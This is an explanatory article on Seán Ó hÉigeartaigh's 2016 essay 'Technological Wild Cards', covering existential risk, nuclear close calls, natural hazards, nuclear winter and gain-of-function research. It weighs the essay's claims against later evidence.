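# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay "Technological Wild Cards: Existential Risk and a Changing Humanity"

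## What is the essay, and what does it mean by a "wild card"?

"Technological Wild Cards: Existential Risk and a Changing Humanity" is a 2016 essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh about dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently stunt it. He wrote it for general readers as a chapter in a book that the Spanish bank BBVA offers free on OpenMind, its website for popular writing on science and society. He argues that humanity has always faced natural threats, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but that the gravest threats now come from its own growing power and its weak ability to coordinate the use of that power. By "wild cards" he means a few technologies that could each change the course of civilisation. In the English abstract on OpenMind, he suggests that the greatest risks may result from "our own scientific and civilizational progress", but he also expects the coming century's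 science to supply "powerful solutions".

### The author and the book

When he wrote the essay, Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which the astronomer Martin Rees helped to found. According to his author note, OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he was also helping to develop the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new venture of Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley on the opportunities and challenges of AI. Earlier he had run research programmes on emerging technologies and catastrophic risk modelling at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At Oxford he also set up a partnership with the reinsurance industry, according to the profile *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. His doctorate, from Trinity College Dublin, is in genomics, and the essay covers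 viruses and synthetic biology at greater length than AI.

In a closing note, he discloses that the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded his work at the time and adds that the views are his own. He has since left the directorship of CSER and moved towards AI. He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that CSER and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence run together. It covers the global risks and governance of advanced AI, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

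The Spanish edition of the book, BBVA's *El próximo paso*, has a 2016 copyright, and two remarks in the essay narrow the date further. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions that North Korea has just carried out its most ambitious nuclear test so far, which fits the test of 9 September 2016. He also describes the Partnership on AI, which five leading companies set up to discuss the technology's effects on society, as newly announced, and the companies announced it on 28 September. So he must have finished the text in the last months of 2016. Citations that date the essay to 2017 probably use the date of a web page, CSER's *Technological Wild Cards* (2017), which listed the essay on 1 August of that year.

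The English edition, *The Next Step: Exponential Life*, is the ninth book in BBVA's annual series and has twenty authors. Its theme is what BBVA calls exponential technologies, meaning fields such as robotics, genetics and AI whose progress keeps accelerating. The tone is mostly hopeful. Aubrey de Grey writes on reversing ageing, and BBVA's chairman, Francisco González, wrote the foreword and a chapter on the future of banking. Three chapters are closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes on AI that would be provably beneficial. According to OpenMind's summary, the economist Robin Hanson expects brain emulations, software copies of human brains, to dominate the world. Rees, in the chapter straight after Ó hÉigeartaigh's, writes about interstellar travel and the beings that might come after humans. Because other chapters cover AI so fully, Ó hÉigeartaigh could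 be brief about it, and he refers his readers to them.

He spoke at two of the launch events. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to OpenMind's *Exponential Life has Begun*, he called the twenty-first century the most consequential for the existence of the species, but described the risks of technological progress as controllable. In Barcelona, in November 2017, he put the chance of extinction or a great collapse this century as small but real. According to Madridejos and Catanzaro (2017), in *Humanity is (still) at risk of extinction*, he compared this to insuring a house, which people do because it is reasonable to be prepared, without expecting it to burn. In BBVA's account of the Barcelona event, *Francisco González*, he and the bank's chairman both describe themselves as techno-optimists. The label matters because a summary of the essay's dangers alone would make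 it sound much gloomier than it is.

### Existential risk and the survivors at the poles

Ó hÉigeartaigh takes his definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, and calls it the standard one in the field. His later review, *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), gives the same definition in English. An existential risk is one that could bring an early end to the intelligent life that began on Earth, or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways.

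Ó hÉigeartaigh illustrates the second half of the definition with runaway climate change. It might kill everyone, or it might leave a very small number of people alive, scattered around the poles, with too few resources to make further progress in science, technology or culture. They and their descendants would struggle to survive on a much less habitable planet for the rest of the species' existence. This would not be extinction, but it would still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because the survivors could never rebuild.

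The number of deaths therefore does not settle whether a disaster is existential. The essay also gives the example of a volcano that erupted about 75,000 years ago at what is now Lake Toba, in Indonesia. On one disputed reading of the evidence, the eruption killed the great majority of the humans then alive. If that reading is right, its toll came close to that of the polar scenario. The eruption may have posed an existential risk, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors' descendants recovered, spread and numbered 7.4 billion by the time Ó hÉigeartaigh was writing.

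A global catastrophic risk is a broader thing: a risk of serious harm on a planetary scale, including harm from which humanity could recover. Late in the BBVA essay Ó hÉigeartaigh sorts the main dangers by this difference. Among those that civilisation could probably survive in the long run he puts milder global warming, various ecological collapses, widespread famine, most pandemics and even a world war, as long as the armies fight it with conventional weapons. His candidates for an existential catastrophe, apart from very rare natural events, include these:

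- nuclear winter, a long period of darkness and cold after a large nuclear war
- extreme heating or cooling of the planet
- the release of an engineered pathogen, or of an organism that radically changes how the planet functions
- more speculative developments, such as new kinds of weapon, an AI out of control or physics experiments that nobody can yet foresee

He finds it reassuring that this second group is fairly small. But he does not want scholars of existential risk to ignore the first group, because events in it can trigger events in the second. For example, drought and famine could raise tensions between states enough to cause a nuclear war.

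Ó hÉigeartaigh sorts the dangers by whether humanity could recover, but he gives no test for judging how many people, with which skills and resources, could rebuild an industrial society after a collapse. History has no clear precedent for such a collapse, so the boundary between the two groups is much less certain than the definitions make it look. His lists are probably best read as informed guesses about where each danger usually falls.

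### Why the definition protects "a changing humanity"

Bostrom's wording refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to human beings. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks this is deliberate, and it explains the phrase "a Changing Humanity" in his title. He argues that people today differ little biologically from people of 70,000 years ago, but that farming, the steam engine, the storage of knowledge and the ability to work together in large groups have transformed what it means to be human, so that people can now lift more than their muscles alone would allow and look up more than they could remember.

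He expects the change to go further in the coming decades and centuries, as people learn to alter their own biology and extend their abilities by working with machines. In the long run, their descendants might spread through a galaxy that, as far as anyone knows, has no other intelligent life. They might differ so much from present humans, in body and ability, that nobody alive now would recognise them as human. A definition built around *Homo sapiens* would have to count this as the loss of humanity, but Bostrom's does not. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, scholars in the field worry less about what form humanity takes in the distant future than about events that would deprive its descendants of the chance to flourish.

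Oddly, this definition counts a future in which *Homo sapiens* survives unchanged at the poles as an existential catastrophe, but not one in which it gradually gives way to flourishing successors. Whether readers accept this depends on their values. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the whole field to a particular group's values. They would study the risks separately from the ethical questions of whether human extinction would be bad and which forms of society are good.

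Their objection is to a school of thought, but it also applies to this essay. Because the definition uses the word "desirable", somebody has to decide which futures count. For Ó hÉigeartaigh, the polar survivors have lost further progress and a future among the stars. Somebody who cares little about either might still pity them, but would hardly consider their fate as bad as extinction. Somebody else might regard the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a terrible loss even if its successors were doing well. The objection is much weaker against the first half of the definition, since people with very different ideas of a good future can agree that they do not want everyone to die in a nuclear winter. For this reason, most of the essay's practical concerns would still apply under a different definition.

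### What counts as a wild card

In futures studies, the systematic study of what may happen, a wild card is normally an unlikely event with very large effects. The work of the American futurist John L. Petersen is a standard source. The article *Wild Cards* (2001), which draws on his book *Out of the Blue*, defines the term as "low-probability, extremely high-impact events". These events may be social, technological or natural. They move fast, are global in scope, directly affect the human condition and can disrupt things for better or worse. No single institution, group or individual can control them.

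Ó hÉigeartaigh uses "wild card" differently, to mean a technological advance big enough to change the course of human civilisation by itself. The definition doesn't depend on how likely the advance is, and it excludes natural events. His first example is nuclear weapons, which had existed for more than seventy years when he wrote. They qualify because they changed geopolitics immediately and irreversibly. They also changed the nature of global risk, since a crisis that starts over something else can now escalate into a nuclear exchange.

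The two definitions can classify the same case differently. A large asteroid impact is a wild card in Petersen's sense because it is improbable, global and sudden, but Ó hÉigeartaigh treats it separately, as one of the old natural dangers. Nuclear arsenals are wild cards only in Ó hÉigeartaigh's sense. Petersen's definition could cover the outbreak of a nuclear war, which is an event, but not weapons that have been in place for decades. The Spanish translation obscures some of this difference. It sometimes translates the term as *comodines*, the jokers in a pack of cards, and sometimes, including in the title, as *imponderables*, which suggests factors that nobody can foresee or weigh. Unpredictability matters to Ó hÉigeartaigh, but he does not define wild cards by it.

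The second half of the essay describes capabilities that people are building on purpose, mostly for good reasons, and asks what happens to the world once they have them. Readers who expect a catalogue of improbable disasters will therefore misread it. Saying that a given disaster is unlikely doesn't answer Ó hÉigeartaigh. A critic would do better to argue that a given technology will never arrive, or that its effects will be too small, or too dependent on other things, to redirect civilisation "by itself". The two kinds of wild card also differ in how much people can control them. Petersen's are beyond the control of any one institution, so it makes sense mainly to watch for them and prepare. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wants people to steer a technology while they are still developing it.

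Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition of a wild card leaves out probability, but applying it to a future technology still requires guessing whether the technology will arrive and how much it will change. The category is therefore clearest in hindsight, as with nuclear weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh is fairly careful about which technologies he puts in it. He states outright that nuclear weapons are a wild card, and he writes that AI may be the boldest of them all. In the same part of the essay, he mentions engineered organisms and geoengineering (large-scale technical intervention in the climate) as fields that scholars of risk are watching, but he never quite says that each is a wild card. He also gives no threshold for how big a change must be to count.

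Nuclear physics is also his example of dual use, meaning science that can be used for both peaceful and destructive ends. The knowledge behind the bomb also made nuclear power possible, which he regards as a workable carbon-neutral alternative to fossil fuels. He calls this a second sense in which nuclear weapons are a wild card. The metaphor works rather well, since a joker takes whatever value its holder gives it. Many of the emerging technologies he discusses are also dual use, so he usually describes each one's potential benefits before its risks.

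### The order of the essay

The essay has five parts. Ó hÉigeartaigh opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and with other times nuclear war came close. The second part defines existential risk, describes the natural dangers humans have always faced, and argues that growing power and poor coordination have created worse ones. The third covers humanity's footprint on the planet: population and resource use, climate change, soil erosion, species loss, and how these affect one another.

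Ó hÉigeartaigh reaches the wild cards of the title only in the fourth part, about halfway through the text, after discussing environmental pressures. This order matches the work of CSER, which he describes as divided between those pressures and transformative technologies. The fourth part is the longest. It starts with the good that technology can do, covers viruses and synthetic biology, geoengineering and AI in turn, and ends with the question of how anyone can forecast or govern advances that experts disagree about. The last part takes its heading from the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it judges humanity to be to catastrophe. In this part, Ó hÉigeartaigh weighs the dangers of these technologies against their promise and argues that humanity must learn, within this century, to cooperate on a scale it has never managed before.

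## How does the essay argue that humanity itself is now the main danger?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that natural disasters could destroy civilisation in any century but very probably won't, whereas people have come close to destroying it several times since 1945. He says the danger is growing because modern societies depend on networks that cope well with small shocks but badly with very large ones, and because humanity is gaining power faster than it is learning to agree on how to use it.

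### Close calls and the coin toss

The essay opens with the story of Petrov, who was on duty in a bunker near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983, watching for an American nuclear attack. Tensions were high that month because Soviet jets had just shot down a Korean airliner. The early-warning system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov had ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He correctly reported a false alarm; a satellite had registered sunlight on cloud tops as missiles.

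Petrov expected a real American attack to be massive, so five missiles made little sense to him. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). It probably mattered that Petrov was on duty, because an officer who knew the software less well might have trusted it. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning this system, which the Soviet forces had put into service before it was fully ready. He was also covering somebody else's shift, according to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the London think tank Chatham House that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites as his source on close calls.

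Ó hÉigeartaigh also mentions a flock of geese that set off a warning system and the 1995 launch of a Norwegian weather rocket, which led Russian officers to open the nuclear briefcase in front of President Boris Yeltsin. He suggests treating each close call as a coin toss, because an officer with a different cast of mind could have started a nuclear war. On that view, humanity has been gambling with its life for seventy years and has been astonishingly lucky.

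He does not work out the odds, but it is easy to do. If every incident had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, and the incidents were independent of one another, the chance of surviving *n* of them would be 1 in 2ⁿ. For ten incidents this is 1 in 1,024. Lewis and colleagues list thirteen between 1962 and 2002, which makes it 1 in 8,192. Either humanity was extraordinarily lucky, or the coins were not fair. The second explanation is easier to believe, and the result depends heavily on how unfair they were:

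| Chance of nuclear war at each incident | Chance of getting through all thirteen |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 88% |

If each incident had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the world didn't need unusual luck to survive. But the chance of a nuclear war in those forty years would still have been roughly even, which is alarming enough for the essay's purpose.

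The odds of avoiding war in the Petrov incident were probably better than even. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone higher in the chain of command might also have recognised the alarm as false. For a war to start, Petrov had to pass on the warning, his superiors had to believe it and the Soviet leaders had to order a launch. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each step had an even chance of happening, the chance of war would have been one in eight.

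The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have been closer to a fair coin toss. According to Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". However, three of the thirteen incidents belong to that crisis, so it would be wrong to count them as separate tosses.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists about 60 incidents, but does not estimate a probability from them because experts disagree about how close each one came to war. If each had carried a 50% chance of war, survival would have been practically impossible, so most must have been much less dangerous than that. One of the incidents involved a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis. In some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo after American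 forces dropped depth charges, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In other accounts, the submarine was never close to firing.

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, goes further and rejects luck as an explanation. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and found that the people in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, been prudent. He places the incidents between "not-so-close" and "very distant". Lewis and colleagues also give human judgement much of the credit, but stress that individuals often had to disobey protocol to exercise it. Both sides can cite Petrov, whose caution was luck unless most officers would have done the same.

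The number of incidents is also uncertain. Governments keep many of the records secret, and Lewis and colleagues warn that the full list may be much longer than theirs. Little is publicly known about China or North Korea. The odds also change from one incident to the next, since armies learn from their mistakes, though not always fast enough. In November 1979 somebody left an exercise tape in the American warning system, which then showed a Soviet attack. The command responsible tightened its rules in 1980. In June of that year a faulty computer chip produced a warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles, and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telling the president when he learned that it was false.

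Observer selection also makes humanity's survival weaker evidence of good odds than it seems. If a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count the close calls, so anyone who looks back will find an unbroken run of survival whatever the odds were. But this applies fully only to wars that leave no observers. A limited nuclear exchange would leave plenty of people to write its history, and there has been no exchange of any size since 1945. The record therefore still gives some reason to think that the odds favoured survival.

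The coin toss works better as an illustration than as an estimate. Lewis and colleagues conclude only that the chance of using nuclear weapons by mistake is above zero and higher than most people had thought, which is easier to defend.

### How low are the natural risks?

Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts this record with the dangers that people have always faced. The impact that probably killed the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago, and he infers that the chance of another such event in a lifetime is about one in a million. The arithmetic is sound, since one event in 660,000 centuries is about 1.5 in a million per century. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but there is also direct evidence. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the large asteroids and comets that pass near Earth, and none is on course to hit it, according to *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum,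 2022).

The essay's figure for the supervolcano under Yellowstone is much less convincing. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that geologists expect a massive eruption there within the next 20,000 to 40,000 years. This would imply a chance of roughly 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 per century, more than a thousand times his figure for an asteroid. Baum cites an estimate of 6 super-eruptions per 100,000 years worldwide, so by the essay's figure Yellowstone alone would account for about 40% to 80% of them. The US Geological Survey's rough figure for Yellowstone, based on the spacing of its three giant eruptions, is 1 in 730,000 per year, or about 1 in 7,300 per century.

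The mistake overstates the danger from Yellowstone, which works against the essay's argument. But the worldwide rate is still about 1 in 170 per century, so one in a million is not typical of natural disasters. The risk therefore depends on how much harm a super-eruption would do. Toba, the largest known in human times, erupted about ten times the mass that defines the category, and recent research suggests that it was less deadly than scholars once thought. Baum cites archaeological evidence that people in India survived it, and climate models in which the parts of Africa where people lived cooled by less than 4 °C. But a much smaller eruption can still hurt a farming society. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives the example of Tambora, which erupted about a hundredth of Toba's volume and caused the "year without a summer" of 1816 and severe food shortages across the northern hemisphere.

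An upper bound on the natural risk can also be estimated from how long humans have survived, without studying each hazard. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the annual risk of natural extinction were high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this reasoning in 2019 to set an upper bound of about 7 in 100,000 per year, a figure that Baum reports. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Observer selection affects this calculation too, since an extinct species cannot do it, but they tried several corrections and found that the effect was small.

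The same reasoning is far less reassuring about nuclear weapons. For an event that has never happened, Baum estimates the yearly risk as one divided by three times the number of years without it. This gives about 2 in a million for 200,000 years, but about 4 in 1,000 for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper. The true risk of nuclear extinction may be lower, but 77 years are too few to rule out a risk that high. The comparison is probably the best support for the essay's claim that the new dangers deserve more worry than the old ones.

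Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, nevertheless objects to the reassuring half of the argument. The long record concerns the survival of the species, but people also care about the survival of civilisation, which is only about 10,000 years old and much younger in its present global form. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the natural threats static, with little sign that their probability or effects are changing on the timescale of civilisation. The hazards do seem static, but the harm they could do seems to have grown. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would not have affected people in the Stone Age. Today it could damage power grids and satellites, and estimates of the frequency of such storms range from once in 100 years to once in 500.

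Natural and human dangers can also combine. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when a small asteroid or similar object drew some kind of military reaction. He suggests that a government could mistake the explosion of such an object for a nuclear attack, much as Petrov's computer registered sunlight as missiles.

This objection weakens the essay's figures more than its main claim. If solar storms and asteroids are dangerous largely because of what people have built, human activity is an even larger part of the problem. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh take a position close to Baum's in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. They write that technology and interdependence have put humanity in "uncharted waters", and that its past survival is therefore no longer a reason to expect future survival.

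Ó hÉigeartaigh traces the human part of the danger back well before 1945. Gathering in cities made it easier for disease to spread, and the Black Death killed 30% to 60% of Europe's population. Europeans later carried diseases to the Americas that, by his figure, killed 95% of the native peoples. Industry then let humanity extract far more from the planet and support many more people. With the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, humanity gained a weapon that could plausibly threaten the species. As a precedent for life transforming the planet, he cites cyanobacteria, microbes that filled the air with oxygen, poisoned nearly everything then alive and set off an ice age. He thinks humans now have more power over their environment than these microbes had.

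### When networks spread a shock

This power also protects people, at least in ordinary times. Rich countries get their food from many places and keep reserves, so a bad harvest in one region rarely causes hunger. But Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that networks that absorb moderate shocks can fail under extreme ones. Food, energy and water supplies depend on one another, and all three affect finance, communications and political stability, so a failure in one is likely to spread.

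Ó hÉigeartaigh uses the loss of water supplies from the Himalayas as an example of how a disaster could grow. He concedes that nobody knows what the full effects would be, but he thinks it reasonable to expect drought, failed harvests and famine. A financial crisis and mass migration could follow, and then regional wars that might turn nuclear and draw in other powers. He considers it unlikely, though not unimaginable, that such a disaster could grow until it threatened civilisation as a whole.

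Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't estimate the probability of this chain of events. It is easy to overestimate the likelihood of a long chain, because each extra step makes the story more vivid but less likely. If five independent steps each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening would be 1 in 32. But a drought that ruins harvests also makes migration and war more likely, so treating the steps as independent could give too low a figure. Many other shocks could also start a similar chain.

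The evidence is better for the early links than for the last. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, it ejected about one 20,000th as much mass as Toba, yet it shut down air travel across northern Europe. COVID-19 was a much larger shock. It had killed an estimated 12.7 million people by January 2022, according to Baum, who nonetheless judged that it had not so far threatened the collapse of civilisation. The pandemic suggests that global networks are tougher than the Himalayan example implies, although a much deadlier disease could still overwhelm them.

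Other scholars think that research on existential risk pays too little attention to such slow and tangled routes to disaster. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, criticise the focus on "one-hit-KO" risks, meaning single events that could finish humanity directly. They treat risk as the product of three things:

- hazard, the outside source of danger
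- vulnerability, the weakness in a society that makes the hazard harmful
- exposure, the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness

An earthquake, for example, is a disaster only where people live in buildings that cannot withstand it. A society that depends on a few staple crops might likewise collapse after a modest shock. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that governments should repair weaknesses as well as prevent hazards. They add that some weaknesses are deliberate. Nuclear states that keep missiles ready to launch on warning accept a higher risk of accidental war because they believe readiness deters their enemies. On this view, the danger in Petrov's bunker came from Soviet and American policy as much as from a faulty satellite.

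Ó hÉigeartaigh already shares much of this view. His Himalayan example is a boring apocalypse in Liu, Lauta and Maas's sense, at least until the nuclear exchange, and he writes that scholars cannot understand climate change, soil loss and extinctions by studying each separately. The overlap is not surprising, since the three presented their paper at his centre's first conference, in 2016. He is closer to the approach they criticise when he lists the most likely existential catastrophes, nearly all of which are single hazards, and when he asks whether a single technology could redirect civilisation. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh later accept the criticism, but they want research on both sudden catastrophes and slow or cascading ones, and see no reason why one should displace the other.

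Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the comforts of rich countries often rest on exploiting poorer ones, but he sets the matter aside because he thinks the survival of the species depends more on how resilient the best-off are than on how vulnerable the worst-off are. This assumption may hold for a disaster that a few well-supplied places could survive. It fits less well with the chain of events he describes, in which famine and migration among the poor lead to a war that reaches everybody, and with his own point that inequality creates dangers for rich countries too.

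### Does power grow faster than coordination?

Humanity could in principle limit these dangers by acting together, but Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that it cooperates well enough to do so. In a collective action problem, each party follows its own interest and the result is worse for all. A country that burns coal, for example, gets all of the energy but suffers only part of the climate damage. He grants that such problems are as old as humanity and that people have built much better institutions since the two world wars. But he worries that the same failure to cooperate does more harm as populations grow and tools become more powerful.

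Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the 2014 Ebola outbreak as a warning. He describes it as relatively mild, and the disease as one that should have been easy to control, yet it exposed how poorly the world had prepared. He thought humanity was lucky that the disease did not spread through the air after a long incubation period. COVID-19, which did spread through the air, has since given this warning more support than any other in this part of the essay.

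His other main example is resource use. He cites estimates that humanity consumes 50% more each year than the planet can replace, and that if everybody lived like the average American, it would use resources four times as fast as they could recover. These figures measure how far consumption exceeds a sustainable level, but not how close the planet is to collapse, which depends on thresholds he says scientists can barely predict.

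His forecasts for warming and population now look somewhat high:

- **Warming.** The essay gives a range of 2.5 to 7.8 °C if the world carries on as before. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8 °C this century under the policies then in force.
- **Population.** The essay expects nearly 11 billion people in 2100. The UN's 2024 projections have the population reaching a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then falling slightly.

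The two warming figures are not directly comparable, because the essay's range assumes no new climate policy and allows for uncertainty about how strongly the climate will respond, whereas the newer figure is a central estimate that accounts for existing policy. Warming could still turn out well above 2.8 °C, but the top of his range, which he expected to be catastrophic for the whole planet, has become less likely.

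Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that vertebrate species have been disappearing since 1900 at more than 100 times the normal rate, and he worries that the loss of a few key species, such as pollinators, could cause whole ecosystems to collapse. He also wants humanity to stay within "planetary boundaries", nine limits that scientists have proposed for keeping the Earth in a safe state. The 2015 paper he cites found that humanity had crossed four of them, and by 2025 the number had risen to seven, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

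These trends only partly support the claim that humanity's power is growing faster than its ability to coordinate. Cheaper clean energy and climate policy have both helped lower warming forecasts, but only climate policy depends on agreement between governments. Slower population growth has depended even less on treaties. Ó hÉigeartaigh links it to education and women's control over their own lives, and he thinks that with careful planning the planet could comfortably support 7 billion people or more.

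He doesn't measure either power or coordination, so it is hard to say how far one is ahead of the other. For nuclear weapons, some of the relevant things can be counted, and the trends are mixed. The number of warheads in the world fell by two thirds after 1986, according to Lewis and colleagues, but the number of countries that own them rose. When they wrote in 2014, the United States and Russia each still had about 900 warheads that could be launched within minutes or hours.

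## What does it say about each technology, and how have its claims held up?

For each technology, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a benefit and a way it could cause catastrophe, and he usually says how uncertain both are. His worries about nuclear arsenals and engineered biology look at least as reasonable in late 2026 as they did when he wrote the essay. His account of what AI cannot do is largely out of date. He now thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

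### Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter

The nuclear danger that worries Ó hÉigeartaigh most is nuclear winter, which he thinks could ruin harvests for long enough to kill everyone or nearly everyone. He concedes that experts disagree about how large a war would cause it, but he expects the world's remaining arsenals would be enough.

Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires produce soot. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered. The cooling would begin within weeks and peak two to three years after the war, according to the research overview *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

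Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations with 5 million tonnes of soot for a regional war and 150 million for a global one. These amounts are inputs to the climate models, so the simulations can't test whether burning cities would send up that much. That depends on what burns, whether the fires merge into firestorms and how high the smoke rises.

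Estimates of deaths from nuclear war depend on how much soot the fires would produce and spread. In his 2025 review of extinction risks, Ó hÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would kill over 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. He also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and milder effects.

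Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal affects their judgement, but he grants that their critics are not politically neutral either. These motives are a reason to check both sides' work carefully, but they are not evidence about how high smoke rises.

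The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided choosing between the camps. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today. Some had also assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The largest war it proposes for future studies involves 2,000 warheads. It also found that researchers know too little about how much material in cities would burn, and *COMBUST* (2025) now provides estimates for the United States. In 2027, a United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to publish the first UN study of this breadth since 1988. For now, Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that existing arsenals would suffice is plausible, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it.

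Those arsenals may soon start growing. The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments. Militaries held about 9,745 of them for potential use and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. The total has been falling since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than countries deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

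On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the agreement useful but badly insufficient. The three countries have held nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

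Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks nuclear weapons have had benefits. In his view, fear of them led to much closer international cooperation, and without them there might already have been a third world war. No such war has happened, but trade, new institutions and memories of the Second World War could also explain that. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is similarly mixed evidence on whether deterrence works. India attacked bases that, according to SIPRI, probably had nuclear roles, but both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

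Even if he is right, the trade-off looks doubtful by his own standards. Civilisation could probably recover from the disaster the weapons may have prevented, but it might not recover from the one they risk causing.

### Viruses and synthetic biology

Natural diseases are already dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that the 1918 influenza killed more people than the First World War. He thinks virologists will be central to protecting people from the next pandemic. He also thinks some of them may learn which strains are dangerous through gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new properties, such as easier transmission. But an altered virus might escape. He considers the chance low where containment is strict, but reports that some experts think certain experiments are not worth even a low risk.

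His two examples of suspected escapes are not equally strong. For the 1977 influenza outbreak, he cites Rozo and Gronvall (2015), *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*. They agree that the outbreak was probably not natural, because the virus closely matched strains from decades earlier. But they consider a vaccine trial that went wrong a very plausible alternative to a laboratory accident, and conclude that the case matters less to the debate than people had assumed. The evidence is stronger for the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock, which British investigators traced to the Pirbright site, where a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer both worked with the virus. Neither outbreak came from a virus that scientists had made more dangerous, so they are evidence of imperfect containment, not of the specific risks of gain-of-function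 work.

The mousepox result of 2001 is more worrying in one respect, because a check for bad intentions would not have revealed the danger. Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice as pests accidentally produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears a similar change in a virus that infects people or species they depend on.

The US government had paused funding for some gain-of-function research when Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the essay, and resumed it in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. It also suspended such funding elsewhere until officials could write a new policy. The order applies to federal money, so privately funded research needs other rules.

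Synthetic biologists design new biological parts and redesign whole organisms. Ó hÉigeartaigh hopes they will engineer microbes to make medicines and fuels or break down waste. As the tools become cheaper, students and amateurs can join in, and many leaders of the field want it to be as open as possible. He calls this wonderful but warns that it makes it harder to keep track of who could do harm, even though most people in the field mean well. He says he does not know how easy it will be to combine openness with safety.

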